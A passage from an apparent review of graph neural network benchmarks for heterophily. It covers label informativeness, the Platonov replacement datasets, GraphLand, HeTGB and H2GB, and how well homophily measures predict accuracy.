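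The graphs in the last two rows both have an adjusted homophily of zero, but their LI differs by 0.59. A graph can therefore have no homophily and still have quite informative neighbours.

This separation requires at least three classes. With two, a node that never links to its own class can only link to the other one, so LI is 1. If the two classes are equally large, adjusted homophily determines LI completely, and for weak homophily or heterophily,

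$$\mathrm{LI}\approx 0.72\,h_{adj}^2.$$

Because squaring makes small values much smaller, an adjusted homophily of 0.1 or −0.1 gives an LI of only 0.007. LI therefore adds little to adjusted homophily for two-class datasets.

### What LI is when links are random

Like adjusted homophily, LI has a constant baseline. Platonov and colleagues prove that LI is very likely to be close to zero in a large graph whose edge ends are paired at random.

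The theorem has three conditions. The number of edges must keep growing with the graph. The classes must not become so unequal that there is almost no uncertainty about a node's label. The smallest class's share of edge ends must be much larger than $C/\sqrt{|E|}$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $|E|$ the number of edges, so that the frequencies of all class pairs are reliable.

Questions easily meets the last condition. It has two classes and 153,540 edges, which gives a bound of 0.5%, and its smaller class has about 9% of the edge ends. Texas has five classes and about 300 edges, which gives a bound of about 29%. The smallest of five classes can have at most 20% of the edge ends, so Texas fails the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

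LI cannot be negative, so random variation in a small graph pushes it above zero. *When Design Rules Break* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports an LI of 0.15 for Texas. A rough calculation suggests that randomly pairing its links would give an average LI between 0.01 and 0.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reported value. But Texas has only 183 pages, so a few heavily linked ones could have a large effect on its LI.

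### Most heterophilic benchmarks have uninformative neighbours

The table gives values from Platonov and colleagues for 14 of the 28 datasets they measured, ordered by adjusted homophily.

| Dataset | Classes | Adjusted homophily | LI | LI, node-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM-Asia (users by nationality) | 18 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Cora | 7 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| ogbn-arxiv (papers by subject) | 40 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
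| Twitter-hate | 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| wiki | 5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Amazon-ratings | 5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tolokers | 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Questions | 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Minesweeper | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| arXiv-year | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Actor | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| snap-patents | 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Roman-empire | 18 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Genius | 2 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

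Homophilic graphs have high LI because their nodes mostly share a class with their neighbours. Platonov and colleagues point out that ogbn-arxiv and Twitter-hate have similar adjusted homophily but very different LI. The number of classes explains most of this gap. Two equal classes with an adjusted homophily of 0.55 would have an LI of 0.23. Forty equal classes with an adjusted homophily of 0.59 would have an LI of about 0.42, even if the links between classes followed no pattern. A difference in LI between two datasets therefore does not always mean that their classes connect differently.

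Relabelling a graph changes its LI as well as its homophily. ogbn-arxiv and arXiv-year use the same citation graph, but LI is 0.45 when the classes are subjects and 0.04 when they are publication years.

Platonov and colleagues put 15 of their 28 datasets in a less homophilic group, and only Roman-empire in that group has an LI above 0.06. Its LI is 0.11. If its 18 classes were equally large and nodes in each class linked evenly to the other 17 but never to their own, the LI would be only 0.02, so the higher value suggests that particular classes tend to link to each other.

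Label informativeness is not much higher in the original six datasets. Besides Texas, Sharma and Sharma report 0.10 for Wisconsin, 0.09 for Cornell, 0.05 for Chameleon, and 0.00 for Squirrel and Actor. The three tiny WebKB graphs have the highest values, and the values for Squirrel and Chameleon come from the versions with duplicates.

On most heterophilic benchmarks, one neighbour's class gives almost no information about a node's own class. These benchmarks cover a narrow range of heterophily and largely leave out the kind that first motivated the field. In a dating network where 10% of links join people of the same gender, and the two genders have equally many links, label informativeness (LI) would be 0.53. No heterophilic dataset in either paper has an LI close to that. A model that exploits strong patterns between classes could therefore be very useful on such a network but show little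 advantage on the benchmarks.

### What one neighbour's class leaves out

A graph's edges can help classify nodes even when LI is low. Platonov and colleagues acknowledge that LI is calculated from individual edges, so it misses information that only a whole neighbourhood provides. If two equal classes each send 55% of their links to the other class, LI is only 0.007. But if a node has 100 neighbours whose classes vary independently, guessing the less common class among them is right about 84% of the time.

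Some researchers overlook this. *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations* (2025) interprets low LI as meaning that knowing the neighbours' labels does not reduce uncertainty about a node. That is right for a single neighbour, but the labels of a hundred neighbours together can reduce uncertainty substantially even when LI is low. *ASEHybrid* (2026) likewise treats LI as a measure of how useful a node's neighbourhood could be, and proposes changing a graph's edges partly to raise LI.

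LI also doesn't account for which node the neighbour is. In the original Squirrel dataset, LI is 0.00, yet the identities of a duplicated page's neighbours often reveal its class.

LI doesn't depend on node features either. Two graphs with the same classes and links have the same LI, even if the features make the neighbours useful in one graph and redundant in the other.

Ma and colleagues use a measure that considers whole neighbourhoods. They record how each node's neighbours are distributed among the classes, then compare these distributions between pairs of nodes. In Actor, nodes of the same class have neighbourhoods hardly more alike than those of nodes of different classes, which agrees with the dataset's LI of zero. The measure gives one number for every pair of classes, so it is more detailed than LI but harder to compare across datasets.

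### Why standard GNNs can do well under heterophily

LI helps explain why, as Ma and colleagues found, a GCN can do well on some heterophilic graphs and badly on others. They started with homophilic citation graphs and added links between nodes of different classes. For Cora, they arranged the seven classes in a circle. To add a link, they picked a random node, chose one of the two classes next to its own with equal probability, and linked the node to a random member of that class.

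As links were added to Cora, GCN's accuracy first fell and then rose. When edge homophily had dropped from 0.81 to 0.25, accuracy was 86%, higher than on the original graph. With enough added links, accuracy approached 100%.

They then repeated the experiment with noise. With probability $\gamma$, they ignored the circle and chose any other class at random. With edge homophily fixed at 0.25, more noise gave lower accuracy. When the noise was high, accuracy kept falling as they added links.

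The table gives estimates of LI for the two extremes, assuming Cora's seven classes are equally large and its original cross-class links are spread evenly.

| Edge homophily | LI, all added links follow the circle ($\gamma=0$) | LI, added links go to random other classes ($\gamma=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (original Cora) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Close to 0 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

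When both versions have an edge homophily of 0.25, LI is far higher in the one whose links follow the circle. The two versions also have the same number of links, so this comparison is good evidence that the pattern of cross-class links matters. Platonov and colleagues trained four standard models on Ma and colleagues' graphs and likewise found that the models did well when LI was high.

LI does not fully explain GCN's accuracy. By this estimate, LI is lower on the version of Cora with an edge homophily of 0.25 than on the original, yet GCN is more accurate there. This is probably because the added links raised the average number of neighbours from about four to about 13, and an average over more neighbours is less noisy.

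Ma and colleagues' theory shows how the two factors combine. They analyse a random graph with two equal classes whose features follow bell curves with different means. Averaging over the neighbours makes a node easier to classify if its number of neighbours is greater than

$$\left(\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a link between two nodes of the same class and $q$ the probability for nodes of different classes. In this model $(p-q)/(p+q)$ is the adjusted homophily, so the threshold is $1/h_{adj}^2$, or about 0.72/LI when LI is small. If nine links in ten join different classes, two neighbours are enough. If adjusted homophily is 0.1 or −0.1, a node needs more than 100.

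The number of neighbours also complicates an experiment in *Revisiting Heterophily For Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which generated graphs with five classes of 400 nodes each and varied edge homophily from 0.005 to 0.95. Standard GNNs did well at both ends. Platonov and colleagues attribute this to LI, which also follows a U-shaped curve because a neighbour's class again helps predict a node's class when nodes rarely connect to others in their own class.

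But the cross-class links went to the other classes at random, so LI at the heterophilic end cannot be much above 0.14. The number of same-class links also stayed fixed, and homophily fell as cross-class links were added. Under the stated procedure, the average node has about four links at the homophilic end and about 800 at the heterophilic end. The high accuracy at the heterophilic end is probably due as much to the number of neighbours as to how much information each one gives about the node's label.

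## The replacement datasets and their own weaknesses

After documenting the faults of the six old datasets, Platonov and colleagues collected five replacements: Roman-empire, Amazon-ratings, Minesweeper, Tolokers and Questions. They required each graph to be heterophilic by adjusted homophily, to have edges that help with the task, and to have between 10,000 and 50,000 nodes, enough to separate models statistically but few enough for most heterophily-specific models to run. They also required the graphs to come from different fields and differ in structure.

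### Five graphs from five sources

The diameter in the table is the number of steps between the two nodes that are farthest apart.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Links per node | Diameter | Features | Classes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 22,662 | 32,927 | 2.9 | 6,824 | 300 | 18 | accuracy |
| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 93,050 | 7.6 | 46 | 300 | 5 | accuracy |
| Minesweeper | 10,000 | 39,402 | 7.9 | 99 | 7 | 2 | ROC AUC |
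| Tolokers | 11,758 | 519,000 | 88.3 | 11 | 10 | 2 | ROC AUC |
| Questions | 48,921 | 153,540 | 6.3 | 16 | 301 | 2 | ROC AUC |

Roman-empire turns the text of Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire, one of the longest on the site, into a graph. Each node is one occurrence of a word. Two nodes share an edge if their words are next to each other or if one depends grammatically on the other, as an adjective depends on its noun. A node's class is its word's syntactic role, such as subject or object. Platonov and colleagues obtained the roles with spaCy, a language-analysis library, kept the 17 most common as separate classes, and grouped the rest into an 18th. A node's features are its word's fastText embedding, 300 numbers that represent how people generally use the word.

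The nodes of Amazon-ratings are books, music CDs, DVDs and VHS tapes, and the edges join products that customers often buy together. Each product's class is its average rating, grouped into five levels. Its features are the average of the fastText embeddings of the words in its description. To make the graph smaller, Platonov and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of its 5-core, the graph left after repeatedly deleting every product with fewer than five links.

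Minesweeper imitates the computer game. Its nodes are the cells of a 100-by-100 grid, each linked to the cells around it, and the task is to find the mines, which are a random 20% of the cells. A cell's features give the number of mines among its neighbours, but this number is missing for a random half of the cells.

The nodes in Tolokers are workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka who took part in at least one of 13 projects. An edge connects two workers if they worked on the same task, and the features come from the workers' profiles and performance statistics. About 22% of the workers were banned from one of the projects, and the model has to predict which ones.

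The nodes in Questions are users of the question-answering website Yandex Q who are interested in medicine. An edge connects two users if one answered the other's question between September 2021 and August 2022. The task is to predict which users still had an active account at the end of that period, and 97% of them did. Each user's features are the average of the fastText embeddings of the words in their self-description, plus an extra feature that marks the 15% of users without a description.

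### Thirteen of fifteen places

Platonov and colleagues ran the same 17 models on the replacement datasets that they had compared on Squirrel and Chameleon. They fixed ten random splits of each graph, with 50% of nodes for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing, and trained every model once per split. The table gives mean scores for the graph-free ResNet and the six standard GNNs or close variants, and summarizes the results of the eight heterophily-specific models. "Sep" marks a version with ego-neighbour separation.

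| Model | Roman-empire | Amazon-ratings | Minesweeper | Tolokers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (no edges) | 65.9 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| GCN | 73.7 | 48.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 76.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.7 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| GAT | 80.9 | 49.1 | 92.0 | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| GAT-sep | 88.8 | 52.7 | 93.9 | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| GT | 86.5 | 51.2 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| GT-sep | 87.3 | 52.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
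| FSGNN (specialised) | 79.9 | 52.7 | 90.1 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| Best of the other seven specialised models | 74.6 | 46.0 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Lowest of the eight specialised models | 59.6 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

Standard GNNs took 13 of the 15 top-three places. FSGNN took the other two, including first place on Questions. Platonov and colleagues concluded that recent progress in learning under heterophily was "largely illusionary".

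The heterophily-specific models also did surprisingly badly against ResNet, which does not use the edges. Across eight models and five datasets, 17 of their 40 scores were below ResNet's. No standard GNN scored below ResNet on any dataset. The specialised models' poor results may partly reflect how Platonov and colleagues trained them.

The count treats GAT-sep and GT-sep as standard, although the separation they use comes from the heterophily literature. Together they hold seven of the 13 places. Leaving both out changes little, since standard GNNs would then hold 12 of the 15 places, FSGNN two and ResNet+adj one.

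The benchmark results also support separation itself, at least on some graphs. Adding it to GAT raised accuracy by 7.9 points on Roman-empire and 3.6 points on Amazon-ratings, and raised ROC AUC by 1.9 points on Minesweeper. On Tolokers and Questions, adding it to GAT or GT raised or lowered the score by less than a point.

Ranking the models treats a gap of 0.1 points like a gap of eight, so the margins are more useful than the ranks. On Tolokers, for example, the top three models are within 0.2 points of one another. The best standard GNN clearly beats the best specialised model, FSGNN, only on the two most artificial datasets, by 8.8 points on Roman-empire and 3.8 on Minesweeper. It leads by only about one point on Amazon-ratings and Tolokers, and loses by 0.8 on Questions.

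### Criticisms in the literature

Platonov and colleagues acknowledged from the start that language-processing models would probably solve Roman-empire better than GNNs. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, explains that the five datasets were meant for re-evaluating models reliably when homophily is absent, not for representing realistic uses. It calls Minesweeper synthetic and Roman-empire semi-synthetic, and says that Tolokers and Questions have fewer features than their sources could have provided. Its version of Tolokers, tolokers-2, adds details such as education level and the number of tasks a worker skipped.

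*Position* objects that the datasets came without limits on model size or permitted changes, so the ranking depends on choices that each group makes for itself, though it does not dispute that the datasets are valid. Platonov and colleagues added a two-layer MLP after every aggregation step of the standard GNNs, but ran the specialised models from their creators' code. *Position* reports a retest of GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT with these MLPs and a few other additions removed. On Roman-empire, GCN fell from 73.7% to 44.4% and GAT from 80.9% to 51.1%, both below ResNet, while GraphSAGE fell only from 85.7% to 80.8%. All three models also lost between 4 and 18 points on Amazon-ratings and Minesweeper.

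### What the five tasks really test

Besides being better suited to language models, Roman-empire has the more serious problem that its classes and many of its edges come from the same kind of analysis, presumably the same run of spaCy. A dependency parser links each word to one other word in the sentence and labels the link with the word's role. The dataset uses the links as edges and the roles as classes. Connecting its 22,662 words in a chain takes only 22,661 edges, so the other 10,266, almost a third of the total, come only from the parser.

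In real use, anyone who had the parser's edges would already have the roles and would not need to predict them. This is close to leakage, although the edges do not reveal the roles outright, because the dataset removes their labels and directions. If the parser attached a word to the wrong place, it probably also gave the word a role to match, and a model that reproduces the error is scored as correct. Comparisons between GNNs are still fair in that all of them receive the same edges, but the 23-point lead of GAT-sep over ResNet is poor evidence that GNNs are useful for text. Running the models again on the word chain alone would show how much of that lead depends on the parser.

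The construction also discards some information about word order, because the edges have no direction. "Augustus defeated Antony" and "Antony defeated Augustus" both become a path of three words with the verb in the middle, so a GNN that saw only one of these sentences would have to give Augustus the same role in either case. In the full article, the surrounding text often resolves this ambiguity, but a language model receives the word order as input.

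Platonov and colleagues also chose Roman-empire for its "potential long-range dependencies". Its diameter of 6,824 leaves room for such dependencies, but most of the task must be local. The standard GNNs had at most five layers, so each prediction used only words within five steps, and GAT-sep still reached 88.8% accuracy.

Minesweeper cleanly tests whether a model can combine the numbers on nearby cells, which is different from testing heterophily. A cell's number describes its neighbours and reveals nothing about the cell itself, so ResNet scores 50.9%, about the same as guessing. (In the real game, a cell that shows a number cannot be a mine, but here mines can show numbers too.) Because the rule is known, researchers could generate enough boards to almost eliminate sampling noise, but the benchmark has only one.

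Label informativeness is close to zero on every dataset except Roman-empire. The other four graphs therefore have hardly any pattern in how classes connect for a model like CPGNN to learn, so its poor results on them are weak evidence of how it would perform on graphs where such patterns are strong.

Questions is the largest of the five graphs, but only about 1,500 of its users lost their accounts, and each test set contains roughly 370 of them. At an ROC AUC of 78%, a standard formula gives a sampling error of about 1.4 points for one split, so FSGNN's 0.8-point lead could easily be chance. The task is also easier than a real moderator's, because the edges cover the whole year up to when the outcome is recorded. A website would want to identify such accounts earlier, from less activity.

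Amazon-ratings has the fewest construction problems, but it shares one with Squirrel and Chameleon. Its classes are ranges of a continuous quantity, and accuracy ignores their order.

### Industrial graphs and splits by time

Bazhenov and colleagues built GraphLand to supply the realism that the 2023 datasets lacked. It has 14 tasks on ten graphs, which range from about 12,000 to 2.9 million nodes. Some of the data came from the technology company Yandex's services, including its search engine and maps, and some from open sources, such as purchases at the clothing retailer H&M. Half of the tasks are classification, such as finding fraudulent websites, and half are regression, such as predicting traffic speed on a road.

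Bazhenov and colleagues measured the seven classification tasks by unbiased homophily, which is 0 for a neutral graph. All seven values are positive, from 0.10 for tolokers-2 to 0.98 for predicting the region of a social network's users, so none of the tasks is heterophilic in the strict sense that nodes tend to link to other classes. They describe two of the tasks as homophilic, including detecting fraudulent reviewers at 0.69, and the other five as non-homophilic, including classifying websites by topic at 0.55.

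Two regression tasks come closer to heterophily, where linked nodes tend to differ. On the streaming site Twitch, the correlation between linked users' view counts is −0.41, so popular streamers tend to link to less popular ones. On the web graph, the correlation between linked sites' traffic is −0.21.

The Twitch results fit poorly with the theory that GNNs fail under heterophily because they blend a node with its neighbours. When trained on 10% of nodes, GCN, which does this blending, explained 75.6% of the variation in views, compared with 66.9% for GraphSAGE and 13.4% for a graph-free network. One reason may be that a streamer's views depend on the number of links, which GCN's weighting partly preserves and GraphSAGE's plain average does not. This GCN also had skip connections, which carry a node's own representation forward separately. Bazhenov and colleagues tested no heterophily-specific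 models, so GraphLand shows that standard GNNs can do well on such graphs but not whether specialised ones would do better.

GraphLand's most important finding for the older benchmarks is that accuracy can be much lower when models are tested on newer nodes than those they trained on. The 2023 datasets use random splits, which mix test nodes with training nodes of the same age. For most of its tasks, GraphLand also has a split by time, in which models train on older nodes and predict newer ones, and a harder version that hides the newer nodes during training. The graph transformer GT classified 79.3% of H&M products correctly with a random split, 63.3% with a split by time, and 59.5% when the newer products were hidden.

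Splitting by time can also change which model scores highest. On tolokers-2, GCN scored 60.5 and GraphSAGE 58.4 with random splits, but 46.7 and 17.1 with splits by time. Scores from the two kinds of split are not directly comparable, since a constant guess scores 21.8 with random splits and 8.6 with splits by time. The gap between the models is still large, even allowing for GraphSAGE's standard deviation of 7.7 points. The original Tolokers covers the same platform, so a ranking from its random splits may not hold for workers who joined later.

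### Specialised models on newer benchmarks

Two other benchmarks do include specialised models. *HeTGB* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on heterophilic graphs. This requires the original text, not just numerical features, so the paper rebuilds five familiar graphs from their sources: Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin, Actor and Amazon-ratings. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four rows use fastText features, and the next two use features from Vicuna-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In the last row, Vicuna itself classifies each node from its text after additional training on the task.

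| Model | Cornell | Texas | Wisconsin | Actor | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.4 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 63.3 | 44.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 71.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| H2GCN (specialised) | 65.7 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 50.5 |
| FAGCN (specialised) | 73.3 | 82.5 | 80.4 | 73.8 | 47.5 |
| GraphSAGE, Vicuna features | 75.7 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| FAGCN, Vicuna features | 76.4 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 49.8 |
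| Vicuna alone | 66.7 | 52.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the specialised GNNs as overwhelmingly better than classic ones. This holds against GCN and GAT, but GraphSAGE is much closer. With Vicuna features, it is within three points of FAGCN on all three collections of web pages. The rebuilt Texas still has only 187 pages, so a three-point gap there is about one page in each test set.

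Li and colleagues' Amazon results conflict with those of Platonov and colleagues, who used the same products, links and split proportions. Platonov and colleagues reported 53.6% for GraphSAGE and 36.5% for H2GCN, a 17-point lead for the standard model. Li and colleagues found H2GCN ahead by 2.5 points. None of the GNNs they tested, with either kind of feature, reached the 53.6% that GraphSAGE scored two years earlier. The text features in the two studies are not identical, but differences this large probably have more to do with how each group built and trained its models than with heterophily.

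HeTGB has no ordinary graph-free baseline, such as an MLP on the same features. The closest is Vicuna on its own, which reads only a node's own text and beats every GNN on the two largest graphs. Its 62.1% on Amazon may not be a fair result, though, because Li and colleagues removed each product's average rating from the text to prevent leakage but left in up to five individual ratings. For a product with five reviews or fewer, those ratings determine the label. A language model can read and average them, whereas a GNN receives them only as part of a general summary of the text.

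When Li and colleagues rebuilt Actor, they also changed the task by choosing new classes, such as English actors and Canadian actors, and edge homophily rose from 0.22 to 0.56. They still call the graph heterophilic because it is less homophilic than classic homophilic graphs. Five classes of equal size would give an edge homophily of about 0.2 by chance, so the new Actor is clearly homophilic unless a few classes hold most of the links.

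Real networks often mix several kinds of node and edge, such as papers, authors and institutions joined by citation, authorship and affiliation. *When Heterophily Meets Heterogeneity* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces H2GB, a benchmark of nine such networks with between 154,000 and 13.8 million nodes each. The datasets cover academic papers, online shopping, card fraud, a social network and malicious internet domains. Seven of the nine use splits by time.

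Lin and colleagues measure heterophily by linking the nodes at the two ends of each two-step path, such as paper to author to paper. They compute one minus the adjusted homophily of the resulting graph, then average over all path types. A value of 1 means that linked nodes share a class as often as expected by chance. The nine datasets score between 0.79 and 0.98, so the graphs are neutral or weakly homophilic on average, like most graphs in the older benchmarks, although Lin and colleagues interpret values near 1 as heterophily.

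They ranked 28 existing models and one of their own on every dataset. The averages below put 1 as the best possible rank.

| Kind of model | Models | Average rank of the group | Best model in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignores types | 8 | 13.8 | GraphSAGE (8.4) |
| Built for heterophily, ignores types | 7 | 14.5 | MixHop (6.4) |
| Uses types, not built for heterophily | 7 | 12.3 | R-GCN (5.3) |

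Lin and colleagues say that heterophily-specific methods such as MixHop outperform standard GNNs but do worse than models that use type information. The group averages do not support the first claim, since the seven heterophily-specific models together do slightly worse than the standard group. GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, also ranks above six of the seven. Knowing each node's type seems to have helped more than a design for heterophily.

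The comparison is somewhat unfair to models designed to process a whole graph at once. All models were trained on samples of the graph, which Lin and colleagues note hurt FAGCN and ACM-GCN, both ranked near the bottom. Their own model, H2G-former, handles both heterophily and multiple node and edge types and has an average rank of 1.1, but they developed and tested it on the same benchmark.

Some individual tasks do favour particular designs. LINKX scores 42.8% at predicting a paper's year of publication, and GraphSAGE scores 36.3%. On the social network Pokec, where the task is to predict gender, spreading known labels one step along the edges gives 45.4% accuracy, and spreading them two steps gives 76.7%. This fits the older argument that people two steps away can be more informative than direct friends, although in this version of Pokec two-step paths also connect people who share a hobby.

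### The wider dispute over graph benchmarks

The subtitle of *Position* makes a much broader claim, that graph learning will lose relevance because of poor benchmarks. The paper argues that researchers concentrate on narrow problems, especially two-dimensional molecular graphs, and neglect areas such as chip design, relational databases and combinatorial optimisation. It treats heterophily mostly as a distraction, and suggests that interest in specialised settings such as heterophilic networks is one reason researchers gave less attention to the larger and more useful datasets in the Open Graph Benchmark.

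*Position* also argues that many benchmark graphs have edges that do not help with the task. To test this, it replaced the chemical bonds in three sets of molecules with an arbitrary regular pattern of edges, and compared the two versions using three kinds of GNN. It counts the arbitrary pattern as equal or better in five of the nine comparisons, but the pattern scored higher in only three. Each result averages three runs, with standard deviations of up to 12 points. The GNNs also made predictions about whole molecules, so the results are weak evidence about node classification.

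Papers on graph transformers had long compared their models with a 2021 score for a GNN called GINE. In another experiment reported in *Position*, a retuned GINE had 24% lower error and came close to several transformers. The new version had 22.7 million parameters instead of 3.8 million, so size probably explains part of the improvement, but most of the transformers in the comparison were at least as large.

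*Position* proposes remedies that would apply directly to heterophilic datasets. It recommends that anyone introducing a benchmark explain why a graph is the right way to represent the data, and report results from well-tuned models that ignore the edges or use edges based only on similar features. It also suggests competitions with hidden test sets, so that researchers couldn't choose settings that happen to suit the test nodes.

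*GraphBench* (2025), a new benchmark, covers social networks, chip and circuit design, weather forecasting and algorithm performance, and documents how each dataset was generated. Its tasks include predicting properties of nodes, edges and whole graphs, and generating new graphs. It addresses the complaint about narrow applications more than the question of whether heterophily needs special models, since only its social networks resemble the graphs in that debate.

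GraphLand cites *Position* and shares its concern about practical relevance, but the two differ on where new data should come from. *Position* recommends filling gaps with synthetic graphs, and favours combinatorial optimisation partly because large datasets are easy to generate. GraphLand responds to earlier proposals for synthetic graphs by arguing that researchers should use real data as much as possible, to get unbiased estimates of performance and to show that the methods have industrial uses.

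Researchers have begun to combine the new datasets with the old. Finkelshtein and colleagues use four of GraphLand's classification tasks alongside Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings. Jahn and colleagues add Tolokers and GraphLand's H&M product categories to four Wikipedia and film graphs. They call all six heterophilic, but in the two added graphs, nodes link to their own class more often than they would by chance.

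## How well these measures predict accuracy

Researchers compute homophily and label informativeness (LI) mainly to judge whether a GNN will do well on a graph. In the two largest tests of this use, Platonov and colleagues found that LI tracks GNN accuracy far better than homophily does, while Luan and colleagues found LI unstable and plain edge homophily still competitive. Both groups used artificial graphs, and much of the disagreement comes from how they generated those graphs.

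### Varying homophily and LI separately

Platonov and colleagues used their four-class block model, which can vary LI while keeping adjusted homophily fixed. For each of 208 combinations of the two measures, they generated ten graphs, each with 1,000 nodes and an average of ten links per node. They took the node features from real papers in Cora's four largest classes. They then trained GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and the graph transformer GT on ten random splits of every graph, for 20,800 runs per model.

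They also tested three other sets of graphs. Two were Ma and colleagues' versions of the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, with added links between classes. The third was a series of 39 graphs from LFR, a generator for testing community detection. The communities served as classes, and a single parameter set the share of links that leave a node's community.

The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy. These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and range from −1 to 1. In each cell, the first number is for adjusted homophily and the second is for LI.

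| Model | Block model | Modified Cora | Modified Citeseer | LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.19, 0.76 | −0.31, 0.72 | −0.24, 0.76 | 0.79, 0.96 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.05, 0.93 | −0.24, 0.78 | −0.54, 0.51 | 0.68, 0.99 |
| GAT | 0.17, 0.77 | −0.24, 0.77 | −0.27, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.97 |
| GT | 0.17, 0.77 | −0.23, 0.79 | −0.19, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.97 |

The block-model results are the best evidence that LI predicts accuracy, because the class sizes, features and average number of links were the same in every graph. All four models did well when LI was high, even when homophily was negative.

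The other columns are weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues lowered homophily in the citation graphs by adding links, so the less homophilic graphs also had more neighbours per node. For GraphSAGE on Citeseer, homophily is as strongly related to accuracy as LI is, though in the opposite direction. In the LFR graphs, one parameter drives both measures, so homophily contains about as much information as LI. LI correlates better there because both LI and accuracy rise again when homophily is very low, which a rank correlation with homophily can't reflect.

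Even the block-model result has little bearing on existing benchmarks, because it depends on graphs that combine low homophily with high LI, and almost all real heterophilic datasets have LI close to zero.

### Measures that use features or a classifier

Luan and colleagues compared 11 measures. Besides LI and edge, node, class and adjusted homophily, they included six that take different approaches.

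Generalised edge homophily replaces classes with features. It is the average cosine similarity between the features at the two ends of an edge.

Aggregation homophily comes from Luan, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks*. They worked out how one training step changes the outputs of a one-layer GCN without its non-linear function. If $Z$ holds the true labels, $Y$ the predictions and $\hat A X$ each node's average over itself and its neighbours, the change is proportional to

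$$\hat A X(\hat A X)^{\top}(Z-Y).$$

Each node's output therefore changes with the errors on other nodes, weighted by how similar their averages are to its own. This helps if the similar nodes share its class. Aggregation homophily applies the same idea to labels instead of features. It is the share of nodes whose averages are at least as similar to the averages of nodes in their own class as to those of nodes in other classes. If every link joins a blue node to an orange one, edge homophily is 0 but aggregation homophily is 1. The 2024 comparison calls this measure feature-dependent, although the measure's formula uses only labels and links.

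Neighbourhood identifiability measures whether nodes of one class have similar neighbourhoods. For each class, it tabulates the mix of classes around each node and uses the table's singular values to estimate how many distinct patterns the class contains. Its flaw is that it doesn't compare patterns between classes. If every node had the same mix of neighbours, the measure would give its best score even though the neighbours would provide no information about a node's class.

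The last three measures are classifier-based, using naive Bayes, a linear kernel method and a non-linear one. Each measure samples 500 labelled nodes, fits its simple classifier to 60% of them, and tests it on the rest, once with the original features and once with features averaged over neighbours. After 100 repetitions, a statistical test gives a p-value for whether averaging lowers accuracy. These measures take account of features, labels and edges together, but the p-value soon approaches 0 or 1 when the difference is clear, so it is a better guide to whether averaging helps than to how much.

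### Eleven measures on three kinds of graph

Luan and colleagues used three generators, each with one setting that controls homophily:

- The regular-graph generator keeps the number of same-class links fixed and adds more cross-class links to lower homophily. It has five equal classes.
- The preferential-attachment generator adds nodes one at a time and favours links to nodes that already have many. The classes lie on a circle, and cross-class links mostly join nearby classes.
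- GenCat imitates a real graph, then moves a growing share of each class's links to the other classes.

For each generator, they plotted a measure and a model's accuracy against the homophily setting, then compared the two curves using Pearson correlation and Fréchet distance. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two is to a straight line. Fréchet distance measures how far apart the curves are, so smaller is better. It is often explained as the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other without either turning back.

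The table gives the results for GCN, with the Pearson correlation first and the Fréchet distance second.

| Measure | Regular graphs | Preferential attachment | GenCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | 0.75, 0.53 | 0.86, 0.19 | 0.99, 0.27 |
| Node homophily | 0.76, 0.51 | 0.86, 0.19 | 0.99, 0.27 |
| Class homophily | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.94, 0.07 | 1.00, 0.15 |
| Adjusted homophily | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.86, 0.19 | 0.99, 0.27 |
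| Generalised edge homophily | 0.26, 0.64 | 0.87, 0.94 | 0.42, 0.26 |
| Aggregation homophily | 0.82, 0.37 | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.84, 0.42 |
| LI | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.14 |
| Neighbourhood identifiability | 0.88, 0.51 | 0.97, 0.50 | 0.87, 0.26 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.80, 0.48 | 0.87, 0.38 |
| Linear kernel | 0.91, 0.63 | −0.23, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.88 |
| Non-linear kernel | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.83, 0.67 | 0.74, 0.36 |

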